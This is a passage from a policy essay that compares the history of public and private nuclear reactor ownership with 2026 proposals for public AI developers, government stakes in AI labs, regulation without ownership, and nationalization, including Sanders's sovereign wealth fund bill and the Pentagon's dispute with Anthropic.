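Three Mile Island did more damage, but one accident under each type of owner cannot show which was safer. The TVA, a public owner with no shareholders to satisfy, still let its standards slip, and its record in the next decade was poor. By August 1985 it had shut down all five of its operating reactors because of safety and management problems, while employees at the unfinished Watts Bar plant were complaining about the quality of construction. One reactor at Sequoyah, near Chattanooga, restarted in 1988, but the first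 at Browns Ferry did not restart until 1991, and the last not until 2007.

Local public ownership could make a utility more accountable by letting citizens vote on its reactor. In June 1989 the voters of Sacramento's municipal utility district closed Rancho Seco, their unreliable nuclear plant, in a referendum. A private utility's customers had no such vote, although political opposition in New York forced the privately owned Shoreham plant to close the same year. Customers of the federally owned TVA had no vote either, since the president appoints its board.

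The AEC's conflict between promoting and regulating reactors was a separate problem from ownership. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened two months before the Browns Ferry fire. The NRC licenses public and private reactors alike. Congress did not have to change who owned the plants to separate the regulator from the promoter.

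### What happened when utilities sold their reactors

In the late 1990s many states stopped setting the price of electricity from power plants, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that charged market prices for the electricity. People sometimes cite two economic studies of these sales as evidence about ownership.

In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram compared changes in performance at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others over the same years. They found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mostly because outages became shorter. At average wholesale prices, the extra electricity was worth about $2.5 billion a year.

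Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it may have improved, according to Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). The paper made a similar comparison using measures such as unplanned shutdowns, workers' exposure to radiation and violations of NRC rules. The results are some evidence against the worry that the new owners were keeping reactors running when they should have shut them down. But they come from ordinary operation, so they are weak evidence about the chance of a rare, severe accident.

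Neither study compares public with private ownership, because almost all the sellers were already private utilities. The main exception was the New York Power Authority, a state agency that sold its two reactors to the private company Entergy in 2000. At most plants, the owner's incentives changed. A regulated utility could usually recover its costs even when a reactor was idle, while the new owners lost money every day a plant was shut. Many of them also ran several reactors and could share staff and experience. A public agency with a large fleet might get some of the same benefits.

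### Public reactor plans in late 2026

Public agencies are again planning reactors, partly to supply data centers for AI, and the TVA is furthest along. On September 29, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) announced in *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor at TVA's Clinch River Site* that the TVA could build a 300,000-kilowatt boiling-water reactor near Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It would be the country's first commercial small modular reactor, a type designed to be built largely from factory-made sections. The NRC finished its review in fourteen months, four months ahead of schedule. The TVA will need a separate license before it can load fuel and run the plant.

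As with Shippingport, a government owner, the TVA, is going first with a design that has no American operating record. If the design works, private utilities can copy it with less risk, and the TVA's customers will have paid for much of what those utilities learn.

New York's plan is at an earlier stage. The New York Power Authority wants at least 1 million kilowatts of new nuclear capacity upstate, and in November it qualified ten developers as possible partners, according to World Nuclear News' *New York names contenders for next step of nuclear programme* (2026). The next day the state published a master plan for 5 million kilowatts. Oswego County Today's *New York Completes Advanced Nuclear Master Plan* (2026) noted that the announcement included no site in Oswego County, which had expressed interest in hosting a reactor.

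State forecasters expect an electricity shortage years before the first of these reactors could run. Fingerlakes1.com's *New York's nuclear plan faces a timing gap as Upstate power demand grows* (2026) also raises the question of who would bear the construction costs and risks. The authority could own the plants, share ownership with a private developer, or promise to buy their power. Each arrangement would split a cost overrun differently between the developer's investors and the state's electricity customers.

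The federal government's plans are larger and less settled. In October 2025 it agreed with Brookfield and Cameco, which own Westinghouse, to arrange financing and ease permits for at least $80 billion of new reactors (S&P Global, 2025). The deal also gives the government an equity stake, according to *US nuclear giant Westinghouse files for IPO* (Camacho, 2026). Westinghouse filed in July 2026 to sell shares to the public.

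In November 2025 Carl Coe, the Energy Department's chief of staff, went further, saying the government planned to buy and own as many as ten large reactors, possibly with money Japan had pledged to invest in the United States. The Japan Times (2025) quoted him as saying that government involvement in private markets was something "you just don't do," but that this was "a national emergency." In the 1950s Gore had also cited an emergency to justify federal reactors, and a Republican administration had opposed him.

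So far the department has offered loans instead. In June 2026 it conditionally committed to lend $17.5 billion for parts for up to ten Westinghouse AP1000s, the large pressurized-water design used at Vogtle (World Nuclear News, *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain*, 2026). The loans cover components that take a long time to make, but not construction. *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans for 10 new large nuclear reactors* (McDermott and Daly, 2026) reported that seven utilities and energy companies had signed letters of intent and that the department would choose five sites, with two reactors at each. Energy Secretary Chris Wright expected that building several at once would create experienced crews and suppliers and make the reactors much cheaper than Vogtle. The French record supports his expectation, provided that the same firms build the same design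 repeatedly.

On September 30, 2026, the American and South Korean governments announced a $120 billion framework for eight more reactors, six AP1000s and two of a Korean design. It sets aside $100 billion for construction and $20 billion for contingencies, and the two governments hope to transfer an advance of $10 billion by the end of the year. Cameco expects the reactors to go on federal sites, according to World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026). Together they would have a capacity of about 9.4 million kilowatts, so the construction budget is about $10,600 per kilowatt before interest. That is roughly $7,000 in 2010 dollars, more than most American reactors finished after Three Mile Island cost, so the planners evidently don't expect costs as low as France's.

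The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Korean government is negotiating to fund Westinghouse nuclear plants in the U.S.* (2026) points out that the framework is not binding. The governments have yet to settle sites, schedules and commercial terms. A reactor on a federal site need not be federally owned, since the government can lease the land to a company. If the Energy Department decides to own reactors and sell their power to ordinary customers, it will probably need authority under a law other than the Atomic Energy Act, because the department inherited the AEC's reactor work and the Act still contains the 1954 limit on selling power commercially.

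## Proposals for public AI developers, public stakes and nationalized labs

The Trump administration's interest in owning shares extends well beyond nuclear companies. It has acquired stakes in more than 20 companies since 2025, according to *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026). In June 2026 the president told reporters that the public could become a partner in AI companies too. A few days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, had proposed that the public own half of the largest ones.

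Critics called both ideas nationalization, a word people also use for arrangements without government ownership. The companies most often in question are the frontier labs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Frontier labs develop the most capable AI models. A government could build models alongside such companies, own some of their shares, direct them without owning any, or take them over.

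| Arrangement | Who owns | Who controls | Who pays | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI developer | The government owns its own developer; private labs keep their owners | Public managers run the public developer only | Taxpayers, and perhaps users | Users, through cheap or free models |
| Public stake | Investors and the government | Depends on the size of the stake and whether it carries votes | Existing shareholders if they give up shares; taxpayers if the government buys them | Investors and the public, in proportion to their shares |
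| Direction without ownership | Investors | Companies, within limits that officials set | Investors and customers | Investors |
| Full takeover | The government | The government | Taxpayers | The government, if there is a profit |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Until 2026, the question of when a government might take control of a frontier lab was discussed mostly among AI safety specialists and in classified policy meetings, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. A dispute over military contracts then brought the question into public debate.

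Anthropic already supplied Claude for classified government work and accepted lawful national-security uses except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defense work.

The military had a reasonable argument that a vendor should not be able to veto lawful operations. Anthropic could answer that no company has to sell its product for uses it thinks are wrong. Huddleston and DeHaven, who write for the libertarian Cato Institute, point out that the government could simply have canceled the contract and chosen another supplier.

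The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 the company sought a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

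The majority's reasoning could apply to any AI company, because every developer can influence its models. Officials worried about that influence can try to gain more control over the private labs or build their own models.

### A public developer beside the private ones

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, argued for public models in a September 2024 report, *The National Security Case for Public AI*. Under its plan, the government would own and operate some layers of the industry, such as cloud computing, data and model development. It would also regulate private AI companies somewhat like public utilities, for instance by making them serve all customers on equal terms. Lockwood's *A critique of the call for public AI* quotes the report at length and disputes most of it.

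The security argument is that if only one or two companies sell something the military needs, their owners can affect national policy by withholding it. The report's example is Elon Musk's control of Starlink, the satellite network that Ukraine has used in its war with Russia. A government with its own models would be less dependent on such companies. It would also employ people who could judge contractors' offers, and contractors would have to price their bids against an in-house alternative, much as public power was supposed to restrain private utilities. A public developer could also work on problems such as veterans' benefits, which, according to the report, companies neglect because there is little money in them.

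Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and has worked on government supercomputers, thinks staffing is the plan's biggest hurdle. The report expressed the hope that people who believed in the mission would work for less, which he calls "patently absurd" for leading AI experts. He expects experts to keep leaving for industry until the government offers not only higher salaries but also a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people.

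He also thinks the report overlooks what the government already does well. The Energy Department's national laboratories have worked with computer manufacturers for decades, and contractors run some of the laboratories. Much of the software that AI developers use is open to anyone, including public agencies. He sees no need for the government to duplicate the whole industry.

This is a strong objection to building everything in-house, but it also suggests how a public developer could work. The government could own the computers and the finished models while a contractor hired the researchers at market salaries. That would ease the staffing problem but sacrifice some of the independence the Vanderbilt report called for.

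In 2024, Lockwood asked for an example of a major technology firm that had withheld a critical product over a political difference with the government. The Anthropic dispute now comes close. The company refused only two uses of its product, and the government had other suppliers, but the disagreement was of the kind the report had predicted.

Several public AI developers already exist. In the best documented case, two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a language model called Apertus in September 2025. They published the model along with its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data, both of which most private labs keep secret. Anyone can use Apertus for free, even commercially. The developers left out material from websites that had opted out of AI training, and about 40 percent of the training text was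 in languages other than English.

Apertus came out of the Swiss AI Initiative, a wider research program that began with 20 million Swiss francs in grants and more than 10 million hours of processor time on a public supercomputer. At a commercial rate of $2 to $3 an hour, the computing would have cost $20 million to $30 million, so the program's initial resources were worth roughly $50 million. This estimate excludes most of the salaries the universities were already paying.

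The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. On general tests of knowledge and reasoning, it scored about as well as a Meta model of the same size from July 2024. It was weaker than the Meta model at mathematics and programming, and well behind the best private models of its time. Apertus is good evidence that public institutions can recruit enough talent to build a useful and unusually open model on a small budget. It does not show whether they could compete at the frontier, which Lockwood doubts, because the Swiss team did not try to.

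Schneier and Sanders's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* also lists Spain and Singapore as countries with public AI labs. Singapore's program has saved money by adapting private companies' open models to Southeast Asian languages, so it still depends on those companies for most of the underlying work. The closest American equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025. Under it, the Energy Department is to build an AI platform for science from its laboratories' computers and data, with help from private companies. This is the kind of partnership Lockwood favors, and it will not give the public an alternative to ChatGPT.

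### Sanders's bill for a half share

A public developer would leave the private labs' profits alone, but Senator Sanders wants the public to have half of them. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), he argues that developers trained their models, mostly without permission or payment, on books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations that millions of people produced. He concludes that AI is a public resource and that the public should share in the wealth it generates. He also wants people to be able to slow AI down, and not leave its future to a few billionaires.

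The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which he introduced on June 18, would impose a tax that companies could pay only in their own newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. The government would then own half the company, and each existing investor's stake would be halved. The government would pay nothing for its shares, whereas it paid $8.9 billion for its 10 percent of Intel.

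Sanders calls the tax a one-time measure, but a company that later issued shares to investors or employees would have to match those for the government too. The main provisions are these:

- The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or large AI models.
- A model would count as large if its training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations.
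- Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business.
- A commission of seven, whom the president would choose from congressional leaders' lists and the Senate would confirm, would vote the government's shares and name directors to each company's board.
- Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment ahead of the company's financial interests.
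- The fund could not bail out a failing company.

The large version of Apertus would fall below the bill's size threshold. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens by six, which gives about 6 × 10^24 operations, a little under two-thirds of the threshold. The bill is aimed at much larger private projects.

With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority. It could usually get a majority itself, because the other shareholders would seldom all oppose it. But if a founder controlled most of the remaining votes, the two sides could deadlock.

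The fund's payouts are less certain than its control over the companies. Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average value. At the $7 trillion that Sanders's office estimates, that comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. But the bill does not require the fund to sell shares, so most of the cash would have to come from dividends, and a company normally pays the same dividend on every share of a given class. To pay the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay their other shareholders the same amount, for a total of $700 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500 paid roughly $630 billion in dividends in 2024. AI companies that spend heavily on data centers are unlikely to pay so much soon. The fund could sell shares to make up the difference, but that would reduce its voting power.

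Sanders's office says that if the companies fell in value, they would bear the losses, not the government. The Treasury would have no purchase price to lose, but the public's half would still lose value, and the yearly payments would fall with it. The dividend from Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites as a model, dropped from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

Sanders was the bill's only sponsor. The Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, and BillTrack50 lists no later action. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged it unlikely to become law under Republican control. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

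### The administration's talks about 5 percent

President Trump came to a similar idea through negotiation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a public stake to him in early 2025, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). By June 2026, senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI executives about companies voluntarily handing over shares, with returns that might go to every American household. Trump said that if people benefited from AI's success, "they're going to like it better."

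In early July the Financial Times reported a more definite proposal, which NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) summarizes. The leading American AI companies would each put 5 percent of their shares into a single government fund modeled on Alaska's. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so its contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion.

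A 5 percent yearly payout on OpenAI's shares would come to about $6 a person. If every company in Sanders's estimate contributed 5 percent, the payout would be about $100 a person. These amounts are too small to replace lost wages, so the plan's value to the companies may be mainly political. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit.

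An arrangement on this scale would probably need an act of Congress, and in July it was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals supported it. In early October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described an AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation.

### Favoritism and political control

Critics of public stakes worry mainly that the government already has great power over these companies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* lists the government's roles as military partner, subsidizer, regulator and customer, and argues that a share of the profits would inevitably bring a say in the companies' decisions. Huddleston and DeHaven say, for example, that a regulator might not enforce a rule that would lower the value of the government's shares, and that an agency might buy from a company the government partly owns instead of from a better newcomer.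 They add that no deal with such a powerful partner is fully voluntary.

The R Street Institute, another free-market group, points to U.S. Steel. The administration holds a "golden share" in the company, a special share with a veto over certain decisions, and used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Steelworkers may have welcomed the decision, but it shows that a president can use a very small stake to overrule managers for political reasons. At an AI company, the same pressure could affect a model's answers about politics.

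David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned of a "central government AI" that could rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behavior. He also said he could almost support Sanders's proposal as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives for frightening the public with predictions of mass unemployment. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that if the executives are right about the jobs their products will destroy, they can hardly complain that partial nationalization is unfair.

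Sanders's bill contains several protections against political control. No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, a president could remove them only for misconduct or poor performance, and they would have to publish their votes every quarter. But since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal, so a court might let a president replace the commissioners at will. The administration's talks produced no comparable public rules, and a nonvoting stake would be a simpler protection in that case.

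A nonvoting stake would still give the government a financial interest in the companies' success. The government already collects 21 percent of most corporate profits in tax, which weakens this objection. But the tax applies to new and old companies alike, while a fund holding shares in a few leading labs would gain when those labs kept rivals out. R Street prefers broad taxes partly for this reason.

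The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, raises a separate problem with Sanders's commission. Antitrust law generally forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competitors, but the commission would put directors with identical goals on the board of every large AI company. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rivals, but the forum doubts that anyone could enforce that ban. The ban also works against Sanders's aim of letting the public slow AI down, because slowing one company would mostly help its competitors, and slowing them all at once would look very much like coordination.

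The bill also faces legal and practical objections. Huddleston and DeHaven cite their colleague Ilya Somin's view that taking half a company's stock without payment violates the Fifth Amendment, whether or not Congress calls it a tax. Congress has broad power to tax, but a tax that companies could pay only by handing over half their shares would be new, and its supporters could not count on winning in court. The Center Square reported analysts' warnings that companies would move abroad. Under the bill, a foreign company that took over an American AI business would count as American for tax purposes if the American business's old shareholders kept most of the company, or if it was still managed mainly from the United States and did substantial business there. Founders could still start their next company in another country.

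### Direction without ownership

The government has been gaining control over AI companies without buying any shares. Some analysts call this soft nationalization, although R Street uses the term for public stakes. The measures range from reporting requirements, through licenses and security clearances, to government approval of executives. Soft nationalization is mainly a forecast of what officials will do. The practical case for it is that each measure can address a particular danger, private investors keep paying for research, the labs keep competing, and the government doesn't have to buy companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

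The Cairo Review describes three stages. First, officials learn what the labs are doing through reports, tests and lists of large computing centers. Second, they gain a say over who may use a model or whether a company may release it. Third, they bring the labs into classified work, where the government gets guaranteed access and the labs get priority for chips and electricity.

The first stage began in 2023, when President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His own order of June 2026 rejected licensing and set up a voluntary 30-day process in which labs could show officials a model before releasing it.

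The administration soon went further in practice by temporarily restricting access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. NBC Palm Springs reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the White House had also asked OpenAI to release a new model, GPT 5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners.

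The Cairo Review found it unclear who had the authority to decide in the Fable 5 case. Intelligence agencies, the White House, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider that had reportedly alerted officials, seem to have improvised. Free-market critics can fairly say that informal pressure gives officials much of an owner's power but few of the responsibilities. Customers may also move to open models, many of them Chinese, if they think Washington could cut off an American one without warning.

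Supporters of stronger oversight can reply that these are reasons for clear rules, with published standards and a right of appeal. Private ownership makes it easier to challenge a government order. Anthropic took the Pentagon to court and won one of its two cases, while the managers of a government lab could hardly sue the president over an order they thought wrong.

### Taking over a lab

Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders propose full public ownership only for labs that fail in the market. They think labs could fail because new models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, when open and Chinese competitors give similar models away.

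If investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic, Schneier and Sanders want the government to split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The data centers would operate like public water or electric utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated rates. The public labs would carry no advertising, train only on properly licensed data, and limit the size of training projects according to their cost and public benefit. Executives and investors would not be bailed out, and researchers would have to accept civil service pay or leave.

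Waiting for an AI company to fail before nationalizing it would solve the problem of price. At $852 billion, OpenAI alone would cost more than four times the roughly $200 billion in research and development that Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages. A bankrupt company would be far cheaper, and its owners would have a much weaker claim to compensation.

It would also leave the government with less to buy. If models lose their value within months, the main asset is the staff, and Lockwood's warning about recruitment applies even more to people whose salaries the new owner has just cut. Schneier and Sanders accept that some would leave, but suggest that private labs might no longer be able to pay them more. They also claim that the best models are nearly interchangeable, but if free models are almost as good, an agency could adapt one, as Singapore does, for much less than running two large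 laboratories would cost. The case for a takeover is therefore strongest if the failing labs still have research teams that nobody else could replace.

The market had not rejected the companies by early October, when Cameron wrote that both were approaching stock offerings worth trillions of dollars.

A government might instead seize a healthy lab for reasons of security. The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington toward much tighter control, and possibly a takeover:

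- a model with widely recognized dangerous abilities, for example in hacking or biology
- a major advance that officials learned about too late
- military dependence on private models
- a Chinese breakthrough or a similar shock from abroad

The magazine also notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It interprets this as contingency planning rather than immediate policy.

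China's government could take over its leading labs much more easily than the American government could, but The Cairo Review expects it to keep steering them from outside. Chinese officials can already influence private developers through rules, purchasing and access to computing power. A state lab could fall behind if its best researchers left, even if it had first claim on the country's chips.

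## Where the reactor precedent fits AI and where it fails

Several writers have already applied this history to AI. They reach different conclusions partly because they start from different years.

Charles Jennings, a former head of an AI company, uses 1946 as his precedent. His 2023 Politico essay, reprinted as Portside's *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, proposes that the government take over the most advanced models, which he calls the "nuclear reactors" of AI, and put them under a new federal commission. Tanglao (2024), *To whom does the world belong*, quotes a later essay by Alexander Hartley, who takes up the comparison and says the AEC left most of the work to contractors but "controlled the core and had all the leverage." James Erwin, of the campaign group Americans for Tax Reform, sees the AEC as a warning. His article in The Hill, *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely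 suffocate US innovation*, argues that the agency put weapons ahead of electricity and that its environmental record discredited nuclear energy.

In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic praise the 1954 Atomic Energy Act for letting companies commercialize nuclear technology under a single federal regulator, and want equally clear federal rules for AI. In *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*, Gioino (2026) uses an earlier precedent, the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created when only about 10 percent of rural Americans had electricity.

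Scholars have paid less attention to ownership. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, sorted 43 works into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None of the groups is about who should own the technology. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, still lists past nationalizations and their bearing on AI as a subject for study. The judgments below are therefore inferences from the two histories unless they are attributed to a named author. Hatz argues that such comparisons can be useful even where the technologies differ, because they can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

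### Who held the technology at the start

In 1954 the government owned the fuel, the reactors and most of the knowledge, so public ownership would have continued if Congress had done nothing. The frontier AI labs, by contrast, will stay private unless Congress acts. A government that wants to own a frontier developer has to buy one, take one or build its own.

Buying a frontier AI developer would cost hundreds of billions of dollars at recent valuations, and so would building one. A guest on Reed's podcast (2026) estimated that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build one. He thought this probably wouldn't happen, because their treasuries would have to borrow for a speculative venture with no business case. The Gore-Holifield program's $440 million for six federal reactors would be a little over $5 billion in 2026 prices, so the new developer would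 cost nearly a hundred times as much.

Taking an AI lab would reverse the moral argument of the 1950s. Holifield could call private reactors a giveaway because the public already owned the technology. Today, investors can say that the government is taking something they paid to build. Gioino reports that the Cato Institute raised a similar objection to Sanders's bill, noting that Norway and Alaska built their public funds from resources the government already owned. This difference most weakens the case for a full takeover and for the half share Sanders proposes. It matters less for a stake that the government buys or a company offers freely.

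The 1930s offer a closer precedent for acquiring private companies. Private utilities sold their systems when towns threatened to build their own. In 1939 the TVA and local public systems paid about $78.6 million for the Tennessee Electric Power Company's properties. No government can pressure a frontier lab this way today, because a public rival would take years and hundreds of billions of dollars to build. A government would have much more bargaining power over a lab that had run out of money.

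Hartley's point about leverage is stronger than the case for a takeover, although he is wrong that Westinghouse operated the power plants. It built reactors that utilities ran. The AEC owned the fuel until Congress allowed private ownership of it in 1964, so for ten years the agency had power over reactors it did not own.

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each item on an international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He proposes that governments let developers accumulate large numbers of chips only if they follow safety rules. A government could do this without owning the chips or the labs, so the comparison helps the case for direction without ownership.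 Belfield concedes that his scheme would be much less effective if better algorithms let developers train powerful models with fewer chips.

### Companies that move too fast

Gore wanted federal reactors because he thought companies were moving too slowly. That complaint does not fit AI companies. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were planning roughly $650 billion in combined capital spending for the year, most of it on data centers and their equipment. Gioino mentions one Meta data center in Louisiana with a planned cost of $27 billion, about five times that of the whole Gore-Holifield program in 2026 prices. Customers are also paying for AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion in May, 47 times its level in early 2025, and that the company was on course for its first profitable quarter. Other labs were still losing large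 sums.

The United States therefore does not need a public developer to get more AI sooner. Gore's argument would become relevant again if investors withdrew, the situation Schneier and Sanders have in mind. The argument is also stronger in countries without their own frontier lab.

The public side's other complaint, that companies neglect unprofitable work, applies to AI now. *Special Compute Zones*, a proposal from the technology policy think tank IFP, argues that a lab that spends enough to keep out Chinese state hackers risks falling behind its competitors. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) similarly argues that companies underfund safety research because its benefits go to everyone.

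A public developer could do some of this neglected work. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) points out that the Energy Department and its predecessors have nearly 80 years of experience protecting nuclear secrets, and that contractors run the department's 17 national laboratories. But public control doesn't guarantee secrecy. Hatz's review cites Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project.

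A careful public developer would not slow the private labs down, and they might speed up if they saw it as another competitor. If the government took over one lab, the rest would keep racing. To slow the whole industry, the government needs authority over every lab, the kind of authority the 1954 Act gave the AEC over reactors. People who cite the Act as a precedent for leaving AI in private hands should accept that it also required federal licensing, which the administration rejected for AI models in June 2026.

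When the AEC licensed reactors, it reviewed whether they were safe, but it did not stop the rush of orders in the 1960s. An AI license that covered only the dangers of each finished model could likewise do little to slow the race.

### What the public paid for

Anderson argued that citizens had a right to atomic power because they had spent money on it. Much of that money went to weapons, but the government had also paid for the specific technology that utilities wanted, such as the pressurized-water reactor.

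Jennings makes a similar claim about AI, saying that the big technology companies have benefited from seven decades of taxpayer-funded research. But public money contributed less directly to AI products than to reactors. Government grants paid for much of the early science, which researchers published for anyone to use, while companies have paid for most of the computing and engineering behind current models. Recent federal programs are small, as Sitaraman and Pascal's own examples show. The White House requested $455 million for an Energy Department AI initiative, less than 2 percent of the cost of Meta's Louisiana data center. A pilot program that gives researchers access to computing depends partly on contributions from the dominant AI companies.

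Training data has no counterpart in the reactor fight. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) bases part of its ethical case for public AI on developers' use of the internet and cultural material, which it considers shared and public. Sanders makes the same argument for his fund. But the American government held legal title to the uranium, and it neither wrote nor bought this material. The people who wrote it live all over the world, and many hold copyrights. Their contribution is a good reason to pay them, or to tax AI companies and spread the money widely, but a less direct reason to give the U.S. Treasury voting shares.

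The government has a stronger bargaining position when companies need something new from it, as reactor manufacturers needed protection from accident liability in 1957. IFP proposes a comparable bargain for AI: the government would help companies get electricity and permits for very large data centers if they met strict security requirements. The Cairo Review notes that the labs also want government support for chips, sales to public agencies and access to foreign markets.

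The government could ask for shares in return for such help, as it did with Intel. That would be easier to justify than a claim based on decades-old research, but the public would also take on some of the risk. Fortune warns that buying into companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year would look more like a bailout than a wealth fund.

### Whether a public model could serve as a yardstick

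In June 2026 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein proposed a "public option" in AI, a government-developed model that would compete with private ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026). Supporters of public power had similarly hoped that federal reactors would restrain private utilities. Their plan depended on features of the electricity business that AI mostly lacks, although the computing behind AI has some of them.

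| | Electricity in the 1950s | AI models | Computing for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's choice | One local supplier | Several suppliers, some of them free | A few large cloud companies |
| Product | Identical kilowatt-hours | Varied, and new within months | Fairly comparable for the same chip |
| Useful life of the main asset | Decades | Months | Several years |
| Who could use public cost figures | State commissions that set rates | Mainly government buyers | Government buyers and other large customers |

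Ordinary users can already switch to another chatbot or to the free models that Schneier and Sanders describe, so a public model would add little pressure on prices. It would also have trouble keeping up with private models. Apertus was more than a year behind a comparable private model when it came out. Lockwood, in *government's role in AI*, expects the government to stay behind because paying customers are more demanding than the researchers who use public computers, who wait if a government machine is late.

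Sitaraman and Pascal's narrower yardstick, an in-house alternative to contractors' bids, would not require the public to use the government's model. It could work well when an agency has spent years fitting one company's model into its classified systems and can't easily switch. That company has something like a local monopoly, and the agency's own model would only have to do the same work adequately.

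A public yardstick would work better for computing than for models. Only a few companies can afford to build cloud systems on the largest scale, and customers can compare their prices for an hour on the same chip. A public data center with open accounts could show how much of that price is profit. This strengthens Schneier and Sanders's case for public computing utilities more than their case for a public research lab. The data center would still have to buy its chips from the same few suppliers, so it could not show whether the chips were overpriced.

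A public lab could also publish what careful testing and security cost, so legislators could judge a company's complaint that they were too expensive. But a small model like Apertus may lack the dangerous abilities the tests are meant to detect. Sitaraman and Pascal therefore want public researchers to have their own frontier models. Guaranteeing them access to private models would be much cheaper and would let them test the systems people use. Published cost figures help only if someone acts on them, and utilities did not act on Shippingport's.

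The TVA comparison fits better where companies neglect customers, as private utilities neglected many farms. In AI, speakers of less common languages are similarly neglected, and the public programs in Switzerland and Singapore have focused on them. But public ownership does not ensure that an agency will keep serving the public well. Welton, Phillips and Luke (2025) note in *Not Just Another Utility* that many people find the TVA's record in the shift to cleaner energy disappointing, and they examine how the agency's institutional design relates to its performance.

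A successful yardstick would also lower the value of a public stake in the companies it competes with. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that governments have to design competition policy and the sharing of AI profits together, because competition shrinks the profits to be shared. If the government had owned half of the Southern power companies that cut their rates to compete with the TVA, its shares would have lost value.

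### When the regulator is also a partner

The Dixon-Yates affair applies most directly to people who advise the government about AI. The Supreme Court's reasoning about Adolphe Wenzell, who advised on a project from which his own bank could profit, also covers an AI adviser who owns shares in a lab or expects to return to a job there.

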